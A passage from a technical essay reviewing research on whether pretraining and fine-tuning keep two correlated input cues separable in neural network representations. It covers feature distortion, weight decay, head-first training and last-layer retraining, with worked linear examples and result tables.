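They also trained ordinary probes on the frozen models. Every pretrained model beat the network trained from scratch, but the probes still needed varied data. On a set of abstract shapes, a linear probe on the larger DINO model was 68% accurate on new combinations after training on 25% of the combinations, and 86% accurate after training on 93% of them. A nonlinear probe improved from 70% to 95%. The DINO features were the same in every case, so the low scores at 25% don't mean that the information was missing, because a probe trained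 on too few combinations can fail to find it.

Uselis and colleagues later surveyed a wider range of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models (SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned images). They rescaled the activations and kept only the part that the probes use. Sums of one vector per cue explained 40–60% of the variation in that part, compared with 12–42% in a network with random weights. The pretrained models scored higher than the random network on every dataset, though the random network also scored fairly high on some. The R² of 0.8 in the earlier experiments was computed without these rescaling and selection steps, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

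The directions for different cues were closer to right angles than in the random network, with an average similarity of about 0.09–0.12 instead of 0.32. Models with a higher R² also tended to be better at naming cues in new combinations. Pretraining appears to push these models towards separate representations, but any simple sum still leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained.

### Which combinations does the pretraining data contain?

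Uselis and colleagues found that captions in LAION-400M rarely or never mention some quite ordinary combinations, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". A larger dataset may not solve the problem, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of objects and properties. Adding a thousand adjectives to a list of ten thousand nouns creates ten million new pairs.

Captions are an imperfect record of what a model's training images show. A photograph of a child's chair shows a small seat whether or not the caption includes the word "tiny". Such omissions probably matter more for CLIP, whose training relies on captions, than for DINO, which doesn't use them.

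*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) also uses the LAION-400M captions as a stand-in for image content. It measures how strongly two words go together by their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ],

where p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. PMI is zero when the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. This separates the frequency of the pair from the frequency of each word, which is useful because common words will often meet by accident.

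A high PMI doesn't mean that a model has rarely seen the cues apart. Suppose each of two words appears in one caption in a thousand, and both appear together in one in ten thousand. That is 100 times as often as they would appear together by chance. But in 400 million captions, 400,000 would contain the first word, and 360,000 of those would not contain the second. The number of examples that show one cue without the other therefore matters more to the argument from pretraining than the cues' PMI does.

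How often each concept appears in pretraining also matters. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that this frequency predicts how well CLIP generalizes to new combinations of concepts. A model is unlikely to have a good representation of a cue that is very rare in its pretraining data, even if the few examples are varied.

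### Hidden factors in sequences of text-like data

Image datasets usually have cues that people can name in advance. Language models learn from sequences of tokens, the units of text they process, and a token's number doesn't show which underlying properties the token reflects. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether the transformer, a language-model architecture, separates such properties when it learns only to predict the next token.

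They generated sequences from five parallel hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers then replaced each set of five symbols with a single number. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible sets, so the transformer received numbers from 0 to 431, with no sign that each one had five parts.

To predict well, the transformer must track what can be inferred about each process from the sequence so far. Three of the processes have three hidden states each, and an ideal predictor would assign a probability to every state. These three probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions. The other two processes work differently but also need two dimensions each. A network therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions to track all five processes separately, but 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track every joint state.

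When the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses no information, because the probability of any joint state is the product of the separate probabilities. But a network with enough capacity could use the larger representation, so we can't tell from the theory alone which one it will learn.

Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. By this measure, the separate representation should need 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. During training, the count fell from about 100 and levelled off at 11. Transformers four times as wide, with plenty of room for the joint representation, gave similar results.

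A low count doesn't establish that each process has its own part of the representation. To check whether each one does, the researchers fixed the symbols from four processes, ran many sequences that differed only in the fifth, and subtracted the average activations to remove the contribution of the fixed four. They repeated this with many different fixed sequences and found the main directions in which the activations varied. They then did the same for each of the other processes.

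If the processes shared no directions, their five separate dimension counts would add up to the count for all the data together. After training, they added up to 14, compared with 12 for the combined data. Shai and colleagues also measured the angles between directions, because counts alone can't show that directions are at right angles. Two lines that cross at a narrow angle also span two dimensions. For all ten pairs of processes, the overlap between one process's two main directions and the other's fell sharply during training. The separation was visible even in the network's first step, which converts each token's number into a vector.

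These experiments gave the transformer nearly ideal data, because every combination of symbols could occur. Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on each other. In one test they arranged them in a chain, with the behaviour of each process depending on the symbols from those before it. The transformer still used about 10 dimensions. The processes were now correlated, but each token still revealed what every process had just produced, so tracking them separately remained as accurate as tracking them jointly. (Varying one process at a time doesn't work easily here, because changing one affects the others. The researchers used linear regression to find the relevant directions instead.)

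A harder test replaced some tokens with random ones. A random token carries no information about any of the five processes, but the transformer can't distinguish random tokens from the rest. Its uncertainty about one process therefore becomes linked to its uncertainty about the others, and a representation that tracks them separately loses some predictive accuracy. Transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The transformers stayed near 10 when up to 5% of the tokens were random. With 10% or more, they later used more dimensions and made better predictions.

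This suggests that transformers tend to separate factors even when doing so reduces their accuracy somewhat, at least early in training. Other architectures showed a weaker tendency to do this. A small recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, also used about 10 dimensions, but a network twice as wide used about 16.

None of these tests included two processes that always matched. If one process were an exact copy of another, tracking either would be enough to predict both, and an efficient network would need 8 dimensions instead of 10. The results support the claim that varied pretraining data leads to separate representations, but they give no reason to expect separation when the cues always appear together in the pretraining data. The transformers were also small, and their data was far simpler than human language.

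### What pretraining can discard or leave mixed

Pretraining may not preserve both cues, even when they are fully independent. Mohamud and Brink (2025) illustrate this in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* with an example in which Alice trains a network for her own task and Bob reuses it for another.

In the simplest version, Alice's task depends on one input, x₁, and Bob's on another, x₂. Alice's network compresses both into a single number, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the inputs are uncorrelated, x₂ doesn't help with her task, so training drives its weight to zero and Bob can only guess. As the correlation approaches 1, the two weights become equal, so the network stores only x₁ + x₂. This is the same problem as with (a + b)·v.

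A network with only one number to store is an extreme case. Mohamud and Brink also trained larger networks on pairs of digit images placed side by side. Alice's network learned to name the left digit, and Bob then retrained only its output layer to name the right one. Alice's network kept some information about the right digit even when the two digits were unrelated. In that case, even with the weights for the right-hand image starting at zero, Bob's accuracy ranged from about 19% to 69%, depending on the type of digit images, while guessing would have given 10%. But much of the information was lost, since a similar network trained directly on handwritten digits reached about 98%.

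The same study includes a case where two cues always appeared together during pretraining. Alice's network learned to read a house number in a photograph on the left, with a clearer handwritten digit on the right. Its accuracy was 78% when the digits were unrelated and 98% when they always matched, evidently because it had learned to use the easier digit on the right. If a pretraining dataset contains a pair like this, pretraining can create the confusion that, according to the argument, it should prevent.

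Alice's task was narrow, and predicting text or matching millions of captions to images rewards a network for representing many more cues. But even if a pretraining dataset shows two cues in every combination, the network may still keep only the one that helps with its training objective.

Cues that survive can be hard to separate. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined three pretrained image models using Waterbirds, a dataset in which bird and background usually match. Linear classifiers predicted both the bird and the background well from the models' frozen activations. The researchers then tried to remove the background.

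First they scored each neuron by how strongly it responded to pixels inside and outside the bird's outline, and discarded those that responded mainly to the background. They judged the result by worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled photographs, keeping the 100 best neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Selecting neurons this way made essentially no difference for DINOv2, even with the best choice of how many to keep. Few of DINOv2's neurons seem to have been specific to either the bird or the background.

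A linear transformation worked much better. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder to split the activations into one part for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else, with a penalty if the bird and background parts depended on each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a linear classifier on the original activations and on the bird part alone. The last column is an estimate of the accuracy such a classifier could reach with balanced training data.

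| Pretrained model | Original activations | Bird part only | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 87.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

Further filtering of the bird part brought the ResNet-50 to 81.7%, though RegNetY stayed below its estimated limit. So the two cues were mixed across neurons, but at least in DINOv2, a linear transformation could largely separate their directions. This fits the definition of separability used here, which doesn't require each cue to have its own neurons.

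The autoencoder required labels for both the bird and the background, and the researchers repeated the rarer combinations until all four were equally common. If the two cues had always appeared together, there would have been no rarer combinations to repeat. Pretraining had given the models a representation in which the cues were nearly separable, but the researchers still needed examples that broke the usual pairing of bird and background to find the separation.

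### When the first two premises hold

The premise that pretraining varied the two cues independently is most plausible for common, visible properties that occur in many combinations, such as the colour and shape of everyday objects. The data don't have to include every combination, but they should include many examples of each cue without the other, and the cues' values shouldn't split into separate groups that never mix. The cues can be strongly associated if the dataset is large enough to contain plenty of exceptions.

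The network will probably represent both cues if its pretraining objective also rewards it for distinguishing them. For a model that learns from captions, this means people should mention each cue in the captions, or at least something that depends on it. We should expect both cues to be decodable if the pretraining data is moderately varied, and closer to linearly factored if it is much more varied. Current image models are somewhere in between, so changing the part of a representation that tracks one cue may also disturb the other.

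CoinRun is a less favourable case than a red square. People photograph coins in many places, so a pretrained image model is likely to represent them separately from their surroundings. The end of a level, however, is defined by its relation to everything else in the game. Uselis and colleagues explicitly leave such relations out of their theory, and most of the measurements above concern properties of a single object or its background. A pretrained model may well recognise the coin and the wall beside it without representing the end of the level.

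## Why might fine-tuning preserve the separation, and why might it erode it?

The third premise of the argument from pretraining is that fine-tuning on matched cues preserves their separation. We can't test this with the two-weight model, because its features are fixed. A two-layer model is the simplest one in which fine-tuning also changes the features.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse such a model. A matrix B, which comes from pretraining, turns the input x into features Bx. A vector v, called the head, turns the features into an output:

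f(x) = v·Bx.

Developers can freeze B and train only the head, or they can train both, which is full fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning changes some features and leaves others alone

Consider any direction u in the space of inputs. With squared error and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the features of u by

ΔB·u = −2η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)(xᵢ·u) v,

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ and their correct outputs yᵢ. The factor xᵢ·u measures how much of the direction u an example contains. If no training example contains any of it, every term is zero, and Bu stays exactly as pretraining left it. Directions that do occur in the training data generally change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

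They illustrate the harm it can do with a two-dimensional picture. Made-up numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. Then B = (1, 1), and the best head is v = 2. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ = 0.

If we train only the head, starting from zero, it rises to 2 and the model is correct on all inputs. If we train both layers, the head and the first entry of B grow together until their product is 2. With very small steps, the difference between their squares stays at its initial value of 1, so the head stops at about 1.25 and the first entry of B at about 1.60. The second entry of B never changes, because x₂ is always zero in the training data. The fine-tuned model therefore computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct only when x₂ is zero. Stopping early doesn't help, because the head is even further from 2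 earlier in training.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for inputs with many dimensions. At every point in training, the error L on new inputs satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here ε is the error in the pretrained features, k is the number of features and w holds the true weights. The quantity φ measures how far the initial head is from the right one, σ is the smallest variation of the new inputs in any direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. When the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the head starts at random, the right-hand side is positive. Under mild conditions, training only the head then gives far lower error than full fine-tuning, and the ratio of the two errors approaches zero as the features approach perfection.

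### Two matched cues

Feature distortion reduces accuracy on new inputs, but the same mathematics implies that fine-tuning preserves the separation between two matched cues. The derivation below applies a formula from Kumar and colleagues to matched cues, which they don't discuss.

Let e_a and e_b be the input directions of the intended cue and the proxy cue, at right angles and of equal length. Ignoring the rest of the input,

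x = a·e_a + b·e_b.

If a = b in every training example, then x = a·(e_a + e_b). The contrast direction, e_a − e_b, is at right angles to this, because (e_a − e_b)·(e_a + e_b) = ‖e_a‖² − ‖e_b‖² = 0. No training example contains any of the contrast direction, so gradient descent never changes B(e_a − e_b). Only the features of the shared direction, e_a + e_b, can change. Each step therefore adds the same vector to the features of both cues. (If one cue is stronger in the input, the direction that stays fixed tilts, but there is still one.)

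For example, suppose pretraining gives cues a and b the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct output is a. To keep the arithmetic simple, the head stays fixed at (1/7, 0). On a matched input with a = b = +1, the output starts at 1/7, below the target of 1, so training lengthens the features in the direction of the head. Training stops once it has added (3, 0) to each cue vector, because the output is then exactly 1.

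| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the intended cue | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Vector for the proxy cue | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Difference between the vectors | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 0 | 0.95 |
| Contrast's share of variance on balanced data | 50% | 3.8% |
| Output when a = b = +1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Output when a = +1, b = −1 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

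The share of variance is measured on balanced data, where all four combinations of a and b are equally common. The total variance is the sum of the squared lengths of the two vectors, which rises from 2 to 16 + 10 = 26. The contrast contributes half the squared length of the difference between the vectors. This contribution stays at 1, so its share falls from 1/2 to 1/26.

By the usual measures of similarity, the two cues have almost merged. They are still separable, however. The activations are now (h₁, h₂) = (4a + 3b, b), so a linear probe can recover both cues exactly:

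b = h₂ and a = (h₁ − 3h₂)/4.

Adding a multiple of (4, 0) to the activations changes only the intended cue, and adding a multiple of (3, 1) changes only the proxy. A low share of variance or a small angle between two cues is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost the difference between them. But nobody could find these two directions from the fine-tuning data, where the activations only move between (7, 1) and (−7, −1).

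The last row of the table shows that the separation doesn't determine behaviour. The model's output on a crossed input has the right sign but is barely above zero, and it stayed there only because the head was fixed. If the head also changes, the output on crossed inputs can move in either direction while B(e_a − e_b) stays the same.

### What can wear the contrast away

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and most developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The training data keep restoring the weights that the task needs. They do nothing for the contrast, because no training example contains it. If each step removes 0.00001 of every weight, then after 100,000 steps the contrast has shrunk by a factor of

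(1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.37.

In the example above, the difference between the cue vectors would shrink from (1, −1) to about (0.37, −0.37), and the contrast's share of the variance would fall from 3.8% to about 0.5%. The contrast's direction would not change, so a probe could still find it in a network without noise.

Fine-tuning runs are often much shorter than this. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on a specialised dataset, with weight decay of 0.1 and peak learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002. Their optimiser multiplies these two settings, so a learning rate of 0.0001 gives the rate of decay in the example. At that rate, the roughly 3,800 steps allowed by their two-billion-token limit would remove less than 4% of an untouched contrast. Weight decay is therefore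 a serious threat mainly in long runs or at high learning rates.

Developers can avoid this shrinkage by penalising distance from the pretrained weights instead of distance from zero. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, write the training objective as

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the pretrained ones. Setting θ₀ to zero gives ordinary weight decay. With the pretrained weights as the anchor, the penalty pulls on a weight only once training has moved it. Fine-tuning on matched cues never moves the contrast, so the penalty leaves it alone. The same is true of LoRA, a common method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them, because weight decay then shrinks only the addition.

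Staying close to the pretrained weights doesn't guarantee better behaviour on new inputs. *MAPS* (2025) applies this kind of constraint to robot models, but the results here come from image classification. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clip art and tested it on photographs, sketches and other styles. A moderate penalty cut the distance from the pretrained weights from 0.59 to 0.34, but accuracy on the other styles stayed at about 41%. A much stronger penalty reduced accuracy to 15%, because the model could no longer learn the task. Their method, which applies the penalty to a layer only when its latest gradient points back towards the pretrained weights, raised accuracy to almost 46%. The experiment didn't control whether any two cues matched, so it can't show how the penalty affects the separation between them.

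The optimiser also matters. Adam, which is more common than plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the proxy is three times as strong in the input, so that every training example is a multiple of (1, 3). Plain gradient descent changes B in proportion to (1, 3), which leaves the features of (3, −1) unchanged. Adam takes steps of roughly equal size for both weights, so it changes B roughly in proportion to (1, 1), and this alters the features of (3, −1). The proof no longer rules out such a change, which might help or harm the separation.

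Noise can hide a contrast that training has left intact. In the example, training has lengthened the cue vectors without shrinking the contrast, so noise of a fixed size does no extra harm. But if the noise grows in proportion to the overall size of the activations, it increases by a factor of √13, about 3.6, and so does the error in reading the proxy cue.

Nonlinear layers are probably the largest difference between the derivation and a real network. The orthogonality argument still applies to the first layer's weights, but later layers receive the first layer's activations as input. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so if two inputs activate any of the same units, their activations are not orthogonal. A picture of a coin in the middle of a level will share many active units with a picture of a coin by the wall, so training the later layers on one will generally change the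 features of the other.

### How far real networks follow the theory

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifts between training and test data. For example, they trained models on sketches and tested them on photographs and paintings, or trained on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. The pretrained models included CLIP and networks that had learned from unlabeled images. These shifts change many properties of the images at once, and the researchers did not control how closely particular cues matched.

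| Method | Average accuracy on data like the training data | Average accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than training the head alone on familiar data and 7 points worse after the shift. It did better on only two of the ten shifts, both to test sets that other researchers had built to resemble the training data closely. Using shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate narrowed the gap, but full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only training. The advantage of head-only training also depended on the quality of the pretrained features, which it leaves frozen. With a weaker pretrained model on one animal dataset, full fine-tuning reached 71% after the shift and head-only training 66%.

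The accuracies fit the theory better than direct measurements of the features do. On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of shifted images move less, but they moved only about 11% less. On the satellite images, they moved more than those of familiar images. So fine-tuning a deep network on one kind of image substantially changes the features of other kinds. These measurements don't directly test a contrast direction, because the shifted images also share a lot with the training images, but we shouldn't expect real networks to preserve a contrast exactly.

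### Training the head first

To limit changes to the features, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network. The features change mostly because a random head makes large errors at the start, and gradient descent corrects them by adjusting both the head and the features. A head that already fits the data leaves little error to correct. On the animal dataset, training the head first reduced the movement of the features to about 0.001, and accuracy after the shift was the best of the three methods on average. Kumar and colleagues also proved that, in the linear model with perfect pretrained features, training the head first leaves the features unchanged and gives no error on new inputs.

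That proof requires the training data to contain some of every pretrained feature direction. Two cues that always match violate this condition, because the difference between them is always zero in the data. With the features frozen at (1, 0) and (0, 1), training the head from zero is equivalent to training the two-weight model, so the weights again stop at (½, ½). Fine-tuning then has no error left to correct, and the features keep their original separation. Training the head first can therefore keep the cues separate, but the output on a crossed input is zero, so the model favors neither cue.

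Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why this method moves the features less. When the head is large, a small change in the features is enough to produce a large change in the output. They used an approximation that treats a network as linear in small changes to its weights, and also recovered Kumar and colleagues' result that directions missing from the training data keep their features.

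The matched-cue example shows the same effect. With a fixed head of (1/7, 0), each cue vector had to gain (3, 0) to bring the output to 1. With a head of (½, 0), each needs to gain only (0.5, 0), and the cosine between the two vectors rises to 0.45 instead of 0.95.

In Tomihari and Sato's experiments with the language model RoBERTa, training only the head increased its size from about 0.95 to 24.8 on one dataset, whereas full fine-tuning hardly changed it. When they varied the head's size directly, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features. A large head also made the models overconfident, but rescaling the outputs afterwards could correct this. Tomihari and Sato's theory covers only a single pass of training in the approximately linear regime, so it may not hold for longer fine-tuning.

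Training the head first reduces feature movement more reliably than it improves accuracy. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on four shifted versions. Average accuracy was 46.6% when they trained the head first, 46.0% with full fine-tuning, and 48.8% when they trained only the head.

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) includes a test of cues that always appear together. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of one of ten kinds of object, and the photograph determined the label. A bird, for example, appeared with a 2. In one training set each kind of object always appeared with its own digit, and in two others it did so 95% or 99% of the time. The test images combined photographs from another collection with random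 digits, so a model that relied on the digit would be right only by chance, about 10% of the time.

| Method | 95% match | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

At 100%, the network trained from scratch evidently relied almost entirely on the digit. The pretrained network with a new head relied mostly on the photograph, even though nothing in its fine-tuning data favoured the photograph, so the preference must have come from the pretrained features. The network had learned from ImageNet without labels, so it probably represented objects more strongly than handwritten digits, and a head trained on matched cues relies more on the stronger one. In this experiment the stronger cue happened to be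 the intended one. If pretraining had favoured the digit, freezing the features would presumably have preserved the wrong preference. Trivedi and colleagues similarly warn that if the head relies on a simple cue, later fine-tuning may provide no gradient towards the complex one.

Full fine-tuning fell to 27.0%, losing most of the benefit, which shows that fine-tuning can change which cue a model follows even when it starts from good features. However, Trivedi and colleagues measured only the models' answers. The fully fine-tuned network may have lost its representation of the photograph, or kept it and stopped using it. The linear derivation allows the second possibility, but only probes could show which one occurred.

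### What pretraining has to supply

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which each input has its own pair of weights, one in each layer. The product of the pair, β, is the input's total weight in the output. The researchers pretrained a network on one task, reset its second layer and fine-tuned it on another task. They proved that fine-tuning reaches the solution with the lowest penalty among all those that fit the data, and that the form of this penalty depends on the scale of the initial weights.

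The paper's three limiting cases imply different outcomes for matched cues. The last column below applies the paper's penalties and is not a result from the paper. It assumes the two weights must add to 1 and the pretraining task gave the intended cue three times as much weight as the proxy.

| Effect of the initial weights | Penalty | Weights of the intended cue and the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning reuses pretrained features with little change | Σ β² / \|β_pretrained\| | ¾ and ¼ |
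| Fine-tuning ignores pretraining and spreads weight widely | Σ β² | ½ and ½ |
| Fine-tuning ignores pretraining and prefers few inputs | Σ \|β\| | Any split with no negative weight |

Pretraining influences the choice between the cues only in the first case, and it then favours whichever cue was more important in the pretraining task, which may be the proxy. Anguita and colleagues also proved that a network can't both depend fully on pretraining and have the strongest bias toward using few inputs. An intermediate regime has some of each, and it worked best when the new task used only a few of the features from pretraining.

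Some refinement of the features during fine-tuning can improve performance on the new task, so changing them as little as possible isn't always best. In image networks pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers tended to improve accuracy. Those tests didn't include crossed inputs. The theory also gives every input its own weights, so it can't describe two cues whose feature vectors move closer together.

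If pretraining never separated the two cues, fine-tuning has no separation to preserve. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) models pretraining as a procedure that keeps the directions in which unlabelled data vary most and discards the rest. A head trained on this representation can use only the directions that remain. When unlabelled data were plentiful and labelled data scarce, the strongest compression gave the best predictions. A representation that is ideal for the average task could therefore lack the direction that separates the two cues, if the pretraining data varied little along it.

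Feng and colleagues reach a related conclusion in their theory of early data exposure. They consider broad pretraining, followed by post-training on a specialised dataset and then fine-tuning on something else. Early exposure means mixing some of the specialised data into pretraining. In their two-layer linear model, some features vary only in the specialised data. Each feature's strength is the product of two numbers, one per layer, and the gradient of each number is proportional to the other. If both numbers are zero after pretraining, neither can grow during post-training, so the feature stays absent.

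Early exposure to the specialised task, during pretraining, can start the network learning such a feature. If the feature has strength β in that task, and a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the task, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ. The network learns stronger features first, and it learns this one if αβ is above a threshold. Later fine-tuning then can't overwrite the feature, because it doesn't vary in the later data and receives no gradient. Without early exposure, post-training has to modify features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning can change those again.

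Like one of these specialised features, the contrast between two matched cues varies in broad pretraining data but is constant in the fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues' theory therefore supports the argument from pretraining in a linear network, provided crossed examples are common enough, or the contrast is strong enough, for pretraining to learn the contrast. The theory's weakness, like that of Kumar and colleagues' model, is that it relies on directions that later training doesn't change at all.

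Their experiments tested whether early exposure makes a capability last longer. In one series, they pretrained language models with 135 million parameters on general web text, with or without some text about music. They then trained all the models on the music text until they stopped improving, and fine-tuned them on chemistry. The models predicted music text about equally well after the music stage, but after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more of the music text during pretraining predicted it better.

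Seeing more music text in total doesn't fully explain this. When every model saw the music text exactly once, saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results right afterwards, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one in all four dataset combinations tested at this size. Results were mostly similar at a billion parameters, but early exposure made no noticeable difference to that trade-off in one combination, where the models learned to follow instructions in the second stage.

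Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they couldn't control. They took the version trained to follow instructions, fine-tuned it on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its earlier training examples. Among examples it had predicted equally well before the chemistry fine-tuning, its predictions worsened roughly a quarter as much on those already familiar to the original pretrained model as on the others. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

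All these experiments measured how well a model predicts a kind of text, and none varied whether two cues appeared together. They make it more plausible that a network can retain what it learned in broad pretraining after narrow training, but a model could still predict music text accurately after it stopped distinguishing two particular cues.

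## What do measurements on fine-tuned image and language models show?

Trivedi and colleagues' experiment with matched digits and photographs did not determine whether full fine-tuning erased the network's representation of the photograph or only stopped the network from using it. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a way to distinguish the two.

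One method starts by fine-tuning a whole network in the ordinary way, on data in which the two cues usually match. The next step is to discard the last layer, freeze everything below it, and train a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all combinations of the cues are equally common. The frozen layers can't learn anything new, so if the repaired model succeeds on inputs where the cues disagree, the activations must already have carried the intended cue in a form that a linear classifier can read.

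This can succeed even when the cues seem to have merged. In the previous section's worked example, a linear classifier could still recover the intended cue exactly.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, with its usual 95% match between bird and background, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the network must classify as blond or not blond. Gender is the proxy in CelebA because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. About half of the people who aren't blond are also women, so the cues disagree much more often than in Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of cues where the network does worst.

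| Network | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, no fine-tuning | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Pretraining makes a large difference on Waterbirds. Without it, even a network with a new last layer does little better than guessing between the two types of bird. On CelebA, the network trained from scratch comes within about three points of the pretrained one. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to dataset size, since Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images and CelebA has more than 160,000. A large training set in which the cues often appear separately can apparently provide much of the benefit of pretraining.

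A network's behaviour was also a poor guide to its features. Increasing weight decay tenfold lowered the fine-tuned network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 24.1%, but training a new last layer still raised it to 88.0%.

### Fine-tuning without any crossed examples

The standard Waterbirds training set contains 240 crossed images, which might be enough for the network to keep the bird and the background apart. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment without them, so the two cues always appeared together while the pretrained network was fine-tuned. They used crossed images only to train the new last layer, with just 56 of the rarest kind.

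Worst-group accuracy was 31.9% with the original last layer and 89.9% with the new one. The pretrained network had scored 88.7% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on perfectly matched data did not measurably damage the bird cue. The small rise means little because the two scores come from different retraining images. This result is more direct evidence for the third premise of the argument from pretraining than the better-known results on 95% matched data.

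They did the same with CivilComments, a collection of online comments, using BERT, a pretrained language model, to pick out the toxic ones. The proxy is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. They kept only toxic comments that mentioned a group and non-toxic comments that didn't. Worst-group accuracy was 8.4% with the original last layer and 66.5% with a new one, compared with 70.1% when fine-tuning had included every kind of comment. Without a score for BERT before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of this came from pretraining. In a similar run on CelebA that left out blond men, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%, but the data still included non-blond women, so hair colour and gender didn't match perfectly.

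Another experiment with perfectly matched Waterbirds images shows how the original last layer used the two cues. Networks classifying the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on birds against plain grey. Networks classifying the background scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds with no bird. Because the cues always matched in training, the two tasks had the same training labels, so both sets of scores describe the same kind of network. On a crossed image, a wrong answer about the bird is a right answer about the background. The scores therefore suggest that these networks followed the bird on between 38% and 64% of crossed images, depending on the combination of bird and background. The two-weight model with equal weights likewise favors neither cue.

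High scores on each cue alone don't prove that the network separates the two cues. A network that stored only (a + b)·v would also score high on both tests, but retraining its last layer could not make it distinguish the two kinds of crossed image. The 89.9% after retraining the last layer rules out such a network for Waterbirds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also took a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds and compared its outputs for whole images, birds alone and backgrounds alone. The output for a whole image was close to the sum of the outputs for its bird and its background. Additivity in the output is a weaker property than linear factoring, which concerns the activations, but we would expect it if the network processed the two cues largely independently and added them at the end.

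Results are more mixed for networks trained from scratch on perfectly matched cues. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture that was harder to classify, and the digit always matched the picture's class. The networks relied entirely on the upper digit, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the lower picture was a 7 or a 9, a new last layer could still identify it with 99% accuracy.

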